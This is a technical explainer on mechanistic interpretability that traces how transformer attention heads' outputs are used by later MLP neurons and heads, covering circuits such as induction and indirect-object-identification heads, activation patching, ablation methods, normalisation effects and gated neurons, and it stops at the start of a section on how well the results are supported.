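# Tracing how transformers use attention outputs in later layers

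## How attention and MLP layers exchange information

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It processes text through a stack of alternating attention and MLP layers. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers are small neural networks that transform the information at each position separately. Much of what a language model can do requires both, with an attention layer moving information from earlier in the text and a later layer using it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains models by their internal computations, have built methods for tracing this information from the component that wrote it to the components that read it.

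### One sentence through one block

A model continuing the unfinished sentence "The letter from Nora Whitfield arrived late because Nora" first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A real tokenizer might well split "Whitfield" in two, but here we count each word as one token, which gives nine. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which is a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. These nine vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, which is the running vector at each token position. Every layer adds its output to this vector, and every later layer reads from it.

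A transformer block has an attention layer and an MLP layer. The attention layer contains multiple heads, often a dozen or more, and each head copies transformed information from earlier positions to the current one. At the ninth position, where the second "Nora" stands, some head might copy information from "Whitfield" and add it to the vector there. The MLP layer then processes the ninth vector without using the vectors at other positions. Each MLP neuron measures how strongly the vector matches one pattern and, if the match is strong enough, adds its own fixed vector. After the last block, the model converts the ninth vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

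MLP layers have no access to other positions, so an MLP layer at the ninth position can use information from the fifth position only if an attention head has moved it there.

### The two parts of a head

Much of the vocabulary for describing how attention and MLP layers exchange information comes from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper rewrites the standard attention equations so that each head splits into two parts.

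The QK circuit is the part that decides where the head attends. Write x_i for the residual stream vector at position i. For a destination i and a source j, the head computes

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j / √d_head

W_Q and W_K are learned matrices that map a stream vector to a shorter query and key, each of length d_head, often 64 or 128. A softmax turns the scores for position i into the attention pattern, a set of weights A_ij that are positive for positions up to i, zero for later positions, and sum to one.

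The score is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in the key vector when the query vector is fixed, and linear in the query vector when the key vector is fixed. In the example, each term in the score between the second "Nora" and "Whitfield" multiplies something present at one position by something present at the other. Models differ in how position enters the score. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) groups the common schemes by the part of the score they change. Learned position vectors, used in the early GPT models, expand the score into four products: content with content, content with position, position with content, and position with position. Rotary embeddings rotate the query by an angle that grows with distance, so the head in effect has a different bilinear form for each distance. ALiBi subtracts a penalty for each token of distance and leaves the bilinear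 part unchanged.

The OV circuit is the part that decides what the head writes once it attends somewhere:

output(i) = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

W_V shrinks each source vector to d_head numbers, the attention pattern sets how much each source contributes to the mixture, and W_O maps the result back to the full width of the stream. A head therefore moves only a small part of the vector at "Whitfield".

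The two parts interact only through the attention weights A_ij. Elhage and colleagues use this fact by running a model twice. They record the attention patterns on the first run and force the model to reuse them on the second. In a model without MLP layers, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens.

### The MLP neuron

A neuron in a classic MLP layer has a vector of input weights w_in, a bias b and an output vector w_out:

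activation = σ(w_in · x_i + b)

output = activation × w_out

The function σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, or GELU, a smoother version of ReLU. The neuron always writes along the same direction, and only the amount varies. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and its output is the sum of what its neurons write.

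The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists ways in which newer models depart from this. Llama 3 uses a gated design, SwiGLU, in which each neuron takes readings with two input vectors, passes one reading through a nonlinearity, and multiplies it by the other. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, where a router activates only a few of many small MLPs for each token, so the set of neurons that could read a given head's output changes from token to token.

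### An exact sum

Since every layer only adds to the stream, the vector at any depth is the embedding plus the output of every head and every MLP layer so far. This is an identity and involves no approximation. It also makes tracing possible. A neuron's first operation is a dot product with the stream, and a dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products:

w_in · x_i = w_in · embedding + Σ (w_in · each earlier head's output) + Σ (w_in · each earlier MLP layer's output)

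If the total is 3.0 and one head's term is 2.1, that head supplied 2.1 of the 3.0. The same holds when many layers lie between the layer that writes an output and the layer that reads it, because multiplying the first layer's output matrix by the second's input matrix gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, a direct connection between the two. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes these connections as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and an edge wherever one node's output can contribute to another's input. A circuit is a sparse part of that graph proposed to explain one behaviour.

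Reading from the stream is a little more complicated than writing to it, because each layer first normalises the vector, which includes dividing it by a number that depends on the whole vector. For a given layer and position, this division scales every term equally, so their relative sizes stay the same. But removing one term changes the scale of all the others, and Elhage and colleagues point out that the division makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

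The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLP layers have written to it, with a hundred neurons for every dimension. Their outputs have to overlap, so individual coordinates of the stream mean little and one has to look at directions instead. Some neurons and heads also appear to clear space by reading a direction and writing its negative. A head's output can therefore still be a term in the sum at layer 20 even if a component between that head and layer 20 has cancelled it.

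Some recent architectures replace the plain sum of layer outputs. In Attention Residuals, as described in *Depth Memory* (2026), the input to layer l is a weighted sum of all earlier outputs, with weights set by a softmax over those outputs. Researchers can still split the input into terms by recording the weights and holding them fixed, but the same output reaches different layers at different strengths. A more efficient version, also described in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), groups consecutive outputs into blocks and gives every output in a finished block the same weight. Hyper-connections split the stream into several parallel streams, which the model mixes at each layer. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. They trained a four-stream model with 781 million parameters and had to freeze its mixing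 matrices to test what each stream contributed.

### The uses of a head's output

Suppose a head has written something to the vector at position i. Apart from the direct route to the logits, a later component can use it in four ways:

- An MLP neuron at position i reads it through its input weights.
- A later head reads it at position i as part of its query, which changes where position i attends. This is Q-composition.
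- A later head, working at position i or after it, reads it as part of a key, which changes how much attention position i attracts. This is K-composition.
- A later head reads it as part of a value and carries it onward. This is V-composition.

V-composition is the simplest to handle mathematically. Two heads composed this way act like one virtual head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices. For example, if each head attends one token back, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Heads linked by Q- or K-composition cannot be merged this way, because these compositions change the later head's attention pattern.

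The best-known case of two heads composing is the induction head, which completes a repeated sequence. In the example, a head in an early layer attends from each token to the one before it, so at "Whitfield" it writes that the preceding token is "Nora". In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "Nora" and compares it with the keys of all earlier positions. The key at "Whitfield" scores high because it contains the information about "Nora" that the first head wrote there. This link between the two heads is called K-composition. The induction head then attends to "Whitfield", and its OV circuit copies the surname to the last position, which raises that token's logit. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, and Elhage and colleagues saw the heads apply it to random tokens repeated three times.

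*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) later defined induction heads purely by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). Different wiring can satisfy this definition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a version that uses Q-composition. An early head at the second "Nora" attends to the first "Nora" and copies its position, and the later head uses that position in its query to find the token right after the first "Nora". This version needs position information in the residual stream, and rotary embeddings do not put it there. The induction head's attention pattern looks the same with either wiring, so a researcher cannot tell from the pattern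 alone which earlier head to look for.

In the original example, the 2021 paper reported that one early head fed the induction heads of its two-layer model. That claim relied on composition scores, which estimate from the weights how much one head reads from another, and the scores had a bug. In the corrected figures, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a separate set of induction heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens. When they ablated the token-level heads (ablation means replacing a component's output with zero, an average, or its value on another input), models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

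MLP layers often play a part too, though the discussion so far has left them out. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained a two-layer transformer with MLPs to predict sequences from random Markov chains, processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They replaced the vector on each connection with its average, one connection at a time, and measured how much the predictions changed. When trained on many chains, the network formed an induction circuit whose queries, keys and values ran mainly through the first MLP layer, although an induction head does not strictly need that layer. When trained on few chains, the network memorised them, using a circuit that builds a representation of which chain it is seeing and then adjusts later layers accordingly. This circuit needed both attention layers and both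 MLP layers.

### Which heads an MLP layer can read

In the original design a block runs its two layers in sequence:

x′ = x + Attn(x), then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The MLP layer reads the stream after the heads of its own block have written to it, so it can use those heads as well as all earlier ones. GPT-2 works this way, as the block formula in *VISIT* (2023) makes plain. Other models run the two layers side by side:

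x″ = x + Attn(x) + MLP(x)

When attention and MLP layers run in parallel, the MLP layer gets the same input as the heads in its block, so it can use the outputs only of heads in earlier blocks. GPT-J introduced this design, and *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) adopted it for speed, citing a 15 percent throughput gain from an earlier codebase. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) used it in all 16 models of a suite built for this kind of research, so the difference comes up often. For example, a head in block 5 can feed into a neuron in the same block in GPT-2 but not in Pythia. Because Pythia also uses rotary embeddings, its first MLP layer receives only the token's own embedding, and the layer's output is a fixed function of that token.

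A model can still work when a block's MLP layer doesn't receive that block's attention output. *Investigating the Role of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformers* (2023) offers the explanation that the attention output is small compared with the stream it is added to. However, a neuron responds to a single direction, so an attention output with a small overall length can still determine whether the neuron fires if it points along that direction.

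### Why the step into the MLP is the harder half

Elhage and colleagues studied models with no MLP layers and called the omission a major weakness of their work. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Researchers can understand less than the remaining third without studying MLP layers, because many attention heads interact with them.

They had two reasons for leaving them out. The less important one is the nonlinearity. Up to the dot product, a neuron's input splits into separate contributions from the embedding and each head, and an appendix to the paper shows how much each token would excite a neuron if a given head attended to it. After the dot product, the nonlinearity prevents this split. Suppose a ReLU neuron gets −1.0 from the embedding, +0.8 from one head and +0.7 from another. The sum is 0.5, so the neuron fires. Removing either head makes the sum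 negative and the output zero. Each head is therefore credited with the full 0.5, and the two credits add up to twice the actual activation.

The bigger obstacle was that nobody could tell what most neurons represented, so knowing that a head drove a particular neuron was of little use. Induction heads can be described in a sentence, but the only neurons that were easy to describe were some about 5 percent of the way into the model, which responded to clusters of similar short phrases. Later work found that typical neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated things. Heads can be polysemantic too, but the early work found plenty that were not. Barez and colleagues, however, cite studies from 2025 and 2026 that found MLP activations more interpretable than this history suggests.

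The large number of possible connections adds to the difficulty. Pythia's 410-million-parameter model has 24 blocks, each with 16 heads, and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. At the usual ratio of four neurons per dimension, each block has 4,096 neurons. The model therefore has about 71,000 pairs of an earlier and a later head, or 212,000 possible connections counting the later head's query, key and value inputs separately. There are about 18 million possible connections from heads to neurons in later blocks.

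A complete trace has to establish four things. The first is what information the head moved from "Whitfield" to the last position, since it can move only a small part of the vector. The second is what at those two positions produced the high attention score, and which earlier components wrote it there. The third is which later neurons and heads read the head's output, and how much of their input it supplied. The fourth is what effect it had on them, including whether a neuron fired that would otherwise have stayed inactive, and what that neuron wrote. If another head reads what the neuron wrote, the same questions apply to that head.

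## Choosing the behaviour, the comparison prompts and the units

Before measuring anything, a researcher has to make four choices that each limit what the trace can show: which behaviour to explain, which prompt to compare the original with, how to score the model's output, and how finely to divide the model into parts.

A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks of 12 heads. The task suits tracing because the answer is a single token and a short rule produces it: list the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one left. They generated prompts from 15 templates with one-token names, so that words with the same role line up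 across prompts. The conclusions therefore cover only sentences of this kind.

### Pairs of prompts

On the Mary prompt, the model's activations reflect many facts at once: the text is English, somebody is giving something, a name should come next, and that name is "Mary". To isolate one of these facts, researchers run the model on a second prompt that differs only in that respect. They then use activation patching, which means copying an internal value from one run into the other and measuring how the output changes. Copying the output of a component that writes the same thing on both prompts has no effect, however important the component is. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts reveals the components that distinguish the two people,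 but not those that establish that the answer is a country.

For the Mary prompt, one could choose among these comparisons:

- "When Mary and John …, Mary" makes "John" the right answer. Both the right name and its place in the sentence change.
- "When John and Mary …, Mary" also makes "John" right, but the right name still comes first. Only the name changes.
- "When John and Mary …, John" keeps "Mary" as the answer and changes only her place.
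- "When Alice and Bob …, Carol" has no repeated name and so no single right answer. It removes everything specific to the task and keeps the grammar.

Small differences between the prompts also help limit interaction effects in patching estimates. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that these effects grow with the distance between the original and the patched activations.

### The logit difference

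The usual score is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John) = (u_Mary − u_John) · x

Here x is the normalised stream vector at the last position, and u_Mary and u_John are the vectors whose dot products with x give the two logits. Since x is a sum of component outputs, each component contributes its own share of the logit difference when the normalisation scale is held fixed. The difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and at that value "Mary" is about 35 times as likely as "John".

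GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3 percent of these prompts, but an average probability of only 49 percent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80 percent for the same model and task. Accuracy is probably lower because it compares "Mary" with the whole vocabulary, whereas the logit difference compares "Mary" only with "John".

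This narrowness is useful because a head that raises every name's score equally adds nothing to the difference, so the trace contains only what separates the two names. But the trace then cannot show how the model comes to predict that a name should come next.

Probability is less useful than the logit difference for measuring individual components. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probability also cannot fall below zero, which hides components that work against the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) used three unrelated names as the comparison, which cut the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. Measuring probability then failed to detect two heads known to lower that answer's logit, but measuring the logit difference still detected them.

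The logit difference can also mislead. Suppose it is −3 on the comparison prompt and +3 on the original. A patch that only breaks the model, making both names equally likely, moves it from −3 to 0, which looks like recovering half the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. They still trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses it as the example of a task score.

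### The circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards, looking at each step for the heads that fed the ones they had already found. Their comparison prompts had three unrelated names. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

- Two previous token heads copy information about the first "John" to the token after it.
- Three duplicate token heads, working at the second "John", attend to the first and write where it stands.
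- Four induction heads, also at the second "John", attend to the token after the first one. Their output serves here as a pointer to the first "John" and a sign that the name is a repeat.
- Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information from the second "John" to the last position. It enters the queries of the name mover heads and turns their attention away from "John".
- Three name mover heads at the last position attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy her name towards the output.
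- Two negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges against confident mistakes.
- Eight backup name mover heads mostly take over when the name movers are ablated. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent.

The right pair of prompts can show what a head's output contains. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with its value on a prompt where "Mary" and "John" had swapped places in the first clause. The correct answer was "Mary" in both prompts, yet the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. Taking the output from a prompt with other names in the same places lowered it only to 2.45. The heads therefore pass on both the name to avoid and its position, and the position matters more.

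The circuit contains no MLP layers, partly because Wang and colleagues searched only for heads. They left every MLP layer running when they ablated the heads outside the circuit, and they counted a route from one head to another as direct even if it passed through MLP layers. In a separate test, ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm. Ablating the first reversed the sign of the logit difference, and ablating all the later ones together brought it down to −1.1. The model therefore needs the later MLP layers as a group to do the task, but the circuit does not explain what they contribute.

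The results would have been different with another pair of prompts. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John" to "Mary" and patched one head at a time, they detected one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names in the first clause instead, they detected all three with almost every variant of the method. They also added random noise to the embedding of the second "John", which needs no matching prompt. The name movers then split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, instead of favouring one as they do on any normal IOI prompt.

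The choice of templates also affects what a study can find. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. The model then preferred "John" 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. This fits a mechanism that detects repeated names. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the researchers could not have found with the original prompts.

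### What to put in place of a removed output

The three main kinds of ablation are zero, mean and resample ablation, which replace a component's value with zero, its mean, or its value on another prompt. Later MLP layers process the replacement as they would any other input.

A ReLU neuron with a bias of −1.5 might receive between 1.8 and 2.2 from a certain head on every prompt, and nothing from elsewhere, so that it always fires weakly. Setting the head's output to zero leaves the neuron's input at −1.5 and stops it firing, even though that output carried almost no information about the particular prompt. Wang and colleagues suspected that later components rely on such constant contributions, and found the results of zero ablation noisy. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) also warns that a zero can be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits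 from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), preserving performance required keeping more components under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

Mean ablation keeps the constant part, but the average may be a value that never occurs. Suppose a head adds 0 to a neuron's input on half the prompts and 4 on the other half, and the neuron fires only when the head adds more than 3. Replacing the head's contribution with the average of 2 stops the neuron from firing on any prompt. The result also depends on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues used prompts with three different names, because an average over IOI prompts would have preserved the fact that some name is repeated. They also averaged within each template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

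With resample ablation the neuron gets 0 or 4, both values it normally takes, but they come from another prompt and may contradict the rest of the stream. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, where the model loses information, from spoofing, where the replacement misleads later components. To separate the two, they searched for the constant that changed the model's predictions least. On IOI, for the median head or MLP layer, this constant did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33 percent as much as mean ablation, and 18 percent as much as resampling from a random IOI prompt. None of these replacements contains information about the current prompt, so the extra damage, which is most of what the three standard methods measured, is all spoofing.

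Resampling from a matched prompt, which uses the same sentence with different names, did much better. The best constant caused 89 percent as much damage as this resampling did. A matched prompt is usually the best choice when one exists, though resampling from it doesn't remove anything the two prompts share.

### Layers, heads, neurons and features

Smaller units give more detail but take more evaluations to test. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that ablating heads one at a time takes one evaluation per head. For GPT-2 small, that means 144 evaluations. The model has only 12 MLP layers but about 37,000 MLP neurons. Automated searches usually test only heads and whole MLP layers, the units that *Query Circuits* (2025) adopts from earlier work.

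Layers, heads and neurons are parts of the model itself, so their outputs add up exactly, with no reconstruction error. However, a head may do several jobs, and a polysemantic neuron's activation does not show which of its patterns was present. Patching neurons singly can also create states that the model never produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose two neurons' activations, plotted as a point, always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can activate pathways that are normally dormant.

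Learned features are directions that each stand for one recognisable property. They are meant to be easier to interpret, though researchers dispute whether they improve on neurons. Finding them requires training a network such as a sparse autoencoder, which reproduces the original activations imperfectly. Grant and colleagues found that the reconstructions for one transformer layer had a measurably different distribution from the natural activations. A later MLP layer that is given the reconstruction therefore again receives an unusual input, and the explanation omits anything the features don't capture.

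Work on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, clearly shows the drawback of coarse units. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studies how the model picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. The behaviour required a large model. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 percent, about the same as guessing among four options, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68 percent. The paper measures how much each component directly raised the right letter's logit above the average for A, B, C and D. Just 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, supplied 80 percent of the positive contributions.

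Lieberum and colleagues could describe the heads in some detail, but for the MLP layers they had only totals. The most important group of heads attends to the right letter and copies it, using queries that depend on other heads' reading of the answer text. Most of the 13 MLP layers strongly favoured one or two letters and had little effect on the others or even suppressed them. A layer's total could come from one neuron that promotes "B", or from hundreds whose effects partly cancel. The same problem arises earlier in the model, where "a large set of MLPs" writes the information that the letter-copying heads read. With whole layers as units, the trace cannot show which neurons wrote it. They recommend using neurons or groups of neurons instead.

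### Keeping positions apart

A head or neuron runs at every token position and may do something different at each. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate token heads matter at the second "John" and the name mover heads matter at the last word. Many automated methods add up a connection's scores over all positions, then include the connection at every position or at none. Averaging scores across prompts by token position also mixes routes, because the second token is "Mary" in some prompts and "John" in others.

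In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) identified two errors that can result from adding up a connection's effects across positions. If a connection helps at one position and hurts at another, its effects can cancel to almost nothing. A connection with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. They tested for both errors on IOI in GPT-2 small by ranking connections with and without each error. In each case, about 17 percent of the top 1 percent of connections changed, compared with about 4 percent when they changed only the sample of prompts.

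Their method scores each connection separately at each position. It also scores the links through which a head reads from other positions, with separate scores for queries, keys and values. On a task where the model must complete a year so that it is later than a given one, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer connections than position-blind ones and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. The method can produce many scores, since a head can link 105 pairs of positions in a 14-token prompt.

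To handle prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues group tokens into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject. A language model can define the spans, and the resulting circuits were about as good as those from human-defined spans. However, the spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, so IOI prompts that start with the right name cannot share the labels "right name" and "repeated name" with prompts that start with the repeated name. Scores within a span are still added together, so positive and negative scores can cancel.

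Some typical questions about the IOI prompt call for these choices:

| Question | Unit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task need the later MLP layers? | All MLP layers after the first, together | Average over prompts with three unrelated names |
| Which heads pass on where the first "John" stands? | Head at one position | Same names, swapped in the first clause |
| Which heads pass on the right name? | Head at the last position | Other names in the same places |
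| Which neurons use what a head wrote? | Neuron at one position | Prompt that changes only what the head moves |
| Which property of the text do those neurons respond to? | Learned feature at one position | Matched prompt without that property |

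## Measuring how much each attention head drives an MLP neuron

A neuron's input before the nonlinearity is its bias plus one term each for the embedding and every earlier head and MLP layer. A head's term is its share:

share of head h = w_in · (what h wrote at this position)

A single run of the model gives every share exactly, provided one holds the normalisation scale fixed.

Consider a ReLU neuron with input weights (1, 2, 0) and a bias of −1, in a stream with only three dimensions. Two heads have added their outputs to the embedding:

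| Component | Output | Share | Input without it | Activation without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (1, 0.5, 0) | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Head B | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Embedding | (0.5, −1, 0) | −1.5 | 3 | 3 |

The shares and the bias add up to 1.5, so the neuron fires at 1.5. Its third input weight is zero, so the 1 that head B wrote in the third dimension has no effect on this neuron, though another neuron might read that value.

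A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its share splits further:

share of head h = Σ_j A_ij (w_in · W_O W_V x_j)

In the sentence about Nora Whitfield, one term of this sum is how much "Whitfield" contributed through this head to a neuron at the second "Nora".

If a head adds the same amount on every prompt, its share carries no information about the prompt, even when that share is large. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the head's share on a comparison prompt. If the head adds 2 on the original prompt and 1.9 on the comparison, only 0.1 of the 2 is due to the difference between the prompts.

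### Shares and removals

Removing head A lowers the neuron's input to −0.5, so its activation falls from 1.5 to 0. Removing head B has the same effect. The two drops add up to 3, twice the neuron's activation, but removing both heads together also lowers the activation by only 1.5. Removal measures how much the activation depends on a head, which can differ from the head's share of the input.

The gap between the two measures depends on how close the neuron is to its threshold. With a bias of 2, the neuron's activation would be 4.5 and it would stay active without either head, so removing a head would lower the activation by exactly that head's share. With a bias of −5, the neuron would already be inactive, so removing a head would change nothing, even though each head would still have a share of 2. A share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the neuron's total input.

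Shares also measure only a head's direct effect on the neuron. If head A had excited a neuron in an earlier MLP layer, and that neuron had excited this one, the earlier neuron's contribution would count toward its MLP layer, not head A.

### What layer normalisation adds

The neuron reads a normalised copy of the stream. In GPT-2 the normalisation is

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Subtracting the mean and applying γ and β are simple enough to fold into the neuron's weights and bias in advance. Only the division by σ remains. Researchers usually record σ on the original run and treat it as a constant, so the shares do not predict exactly how much the input would fall if a head were missing.

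Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates without first subtracting the mean. In the three-dimensional example, the full vector is (1.5, 0.5, 1) and its root mean square is 1.08, so each head's share of the neuron's input becomes 1.85. Removing head A shortens the vector, so the remaining terms are divided by only 0.65 and the input falls by 1.54. Removing head B lowers the input by 1.77. The heads have equal shares but different effects because removing a head also changes the scale. For the same reason, even a head with a share of zero has some effect on the neuron.

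Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for logits. They estimated each GPT-2 small head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with the scale held fixed. They compared this with the true effect, which they found by subtracting the head's output from the final stream vector and letting the scale adjust. Over 1,000 texts, the estimates were off by 49 percent of the average size of the true effect. When they fine-tuned the model to work with a constant in place of σ, the error vanished, as it must mathematically.

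The same kind of division comes before each MLP layer, so shares of a neuron's input have the same weakness, though the error could be larger or smaller than 49 percent. Removing the normalisation only partly solves the problem. The modified GPT-2 models predict text almost as well as the originals, but they are more overconfident and their internals are similar rather than identical, so a share measured in one of them may not hold in the original.

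### Gated neurons have two inputs

Most current open models use gated MLPs. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 as users of the SwiGLU design, in which a neuron computes

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish(z) is z multiplied by the sigmoid of z, so it is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative. The first dot product is the gate and the second is the value (unrelated to the values in attention). Each head therefore has one share in the gate and another in the value.

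Suppose head A adds 3 to the gate only, and head B adds 2 to the value only. With no other inputs, the activation is Swish(3) × 2 = 5.72. Removing either head brings it to zero. If we measured only each head's share of the value, we would attribute the whole activation to head B.

The sign of a share is also harder to interpret for a gated neuron. A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector to the stream, but a gated neuron can also subtract it, when the gate is open and the value is negative. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both in text about the password cracker John the Ripper and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only when its value is negative, so a head that makes the value more negative makes the neuron promote "John" more strongly, even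 though the head's share is negative. Swish also dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs, so a head that pushes the gate's input just below zero can reverse the neuron's output instead of switching it off.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared neurons' gate and value input weights in 12 models. The two sets of weights were nearly orthogonal for most neurons, so different heads could in principle control the gate and the value separately. But in several neurons they studied closely, both dot products detected the same concept. This is possible because two orthogonal directions, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), can both be similar to a third, (1, 1). A head that writes along (1, 1) raises the gate and the value together, and once the gate is well open, doubling the head's output roughly quadruples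 the activation. Gerstner and Schütze chose these neurons from the last layers partly because they were easy to interpret, so the pattern may be less common elsewhere.

To give each head a single number, one has to decide how to divide a product. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, hold the sigmoid at its recorded value and give half the credit to each side of the product. Written out for one head, with g and v for the full gate and value and g_h and v_h for the head's shares of them, the rule gives

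credit of h = ½ × sigmoid(g) × (g_h × v + g × v_h)

In the example, each head gets a credit of 2.86, and the credits add up to the activation of 5.72. The rule guarantees this sum regardless of which head mattered more in practice, and removing either head would still lower the activation by the full 5.72. Arora and colleagues found that the method behind this rule selected smaller sets of neurons than integrated gradients, an older technique that estimates effects by gradually scaling an activation up.

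### Next-token neurons

A head's share of a neuron's input is informative only if we know what the neuron does. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) therefore studies neurons whose function can be read from their output weights. Each of these "next-token neurons" writes a vector that closely matches the embedding of one token, which raises that token's logit. A head that drives the "go" neuron thus helps the model predict "go".

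They did most of the work on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters:

1. They scored every neuron by the largest dot product between its output weights and any token's embedding. Most of the best matches were in late layers, so they kept the top 40 neurons in each of the last five.
2. They ran 10,000 prompts from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. They cut words from the start of each prompt as long as the neuron kept at least 80 percent of its activation. An article about a baseball team in Oakland shrank to "while baseball stadiums can come and", where the next word is "go".
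3. For each prompt they computed every head's attribution score, which is the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights. A head counted as active if its score was more than two standard deviations above the mean.
4. They selected heads that were active on between 25 and 75 percent of a neuron's prompts and gave GPT-4 both the active and the inactive prompts. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation of when the head was active.
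5. They gave GPT-4 only the explanation and ten new prompts that strongly activated the neuron, and asked it to predict on which of them the head would be active.

The clearest example is a head that drives the "as" neuron. The head was active on "will be available as early as" and "would reach as high as", but inactive on "other kinds of work, such as" and "whatever he wants so long as". GPT-4 explained it as responding to phrases that give an approximate time, a range or a comparison. The neuron fires strongly on all four prompts, so the head accounts for only one of the ways the model comes to predict "as". Similarly, two heads drive the "number" neuron in different contexts, one in rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and the other in identifiers, such as "passport number".

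These heads work differently from the name mover heads in the IOI circuit, which copy a word that is already in the prompt. The head for "as early as" recognises a kind of phrase and relies on a neuron to produce the word that completes it. In this example, that word also appears earlier in the prompt, but in the "peaked at number one" example it does not.

The attribution score is the share described at the start of this section, but without a term for layer normalisation. Leaving out σ doesn't change which heads pass the threshold if the threshold is set separately for each prompt, because σ divides all the scores, their mean and their standard deviation by the same number. Leaving out γ could change which heads pass, unless the weights already include it. Because the threshold is relative, a head can pass it while supplying only a small part of the neuron's input, and heads that reduce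 the neuron's input never pass.

### How much the results support

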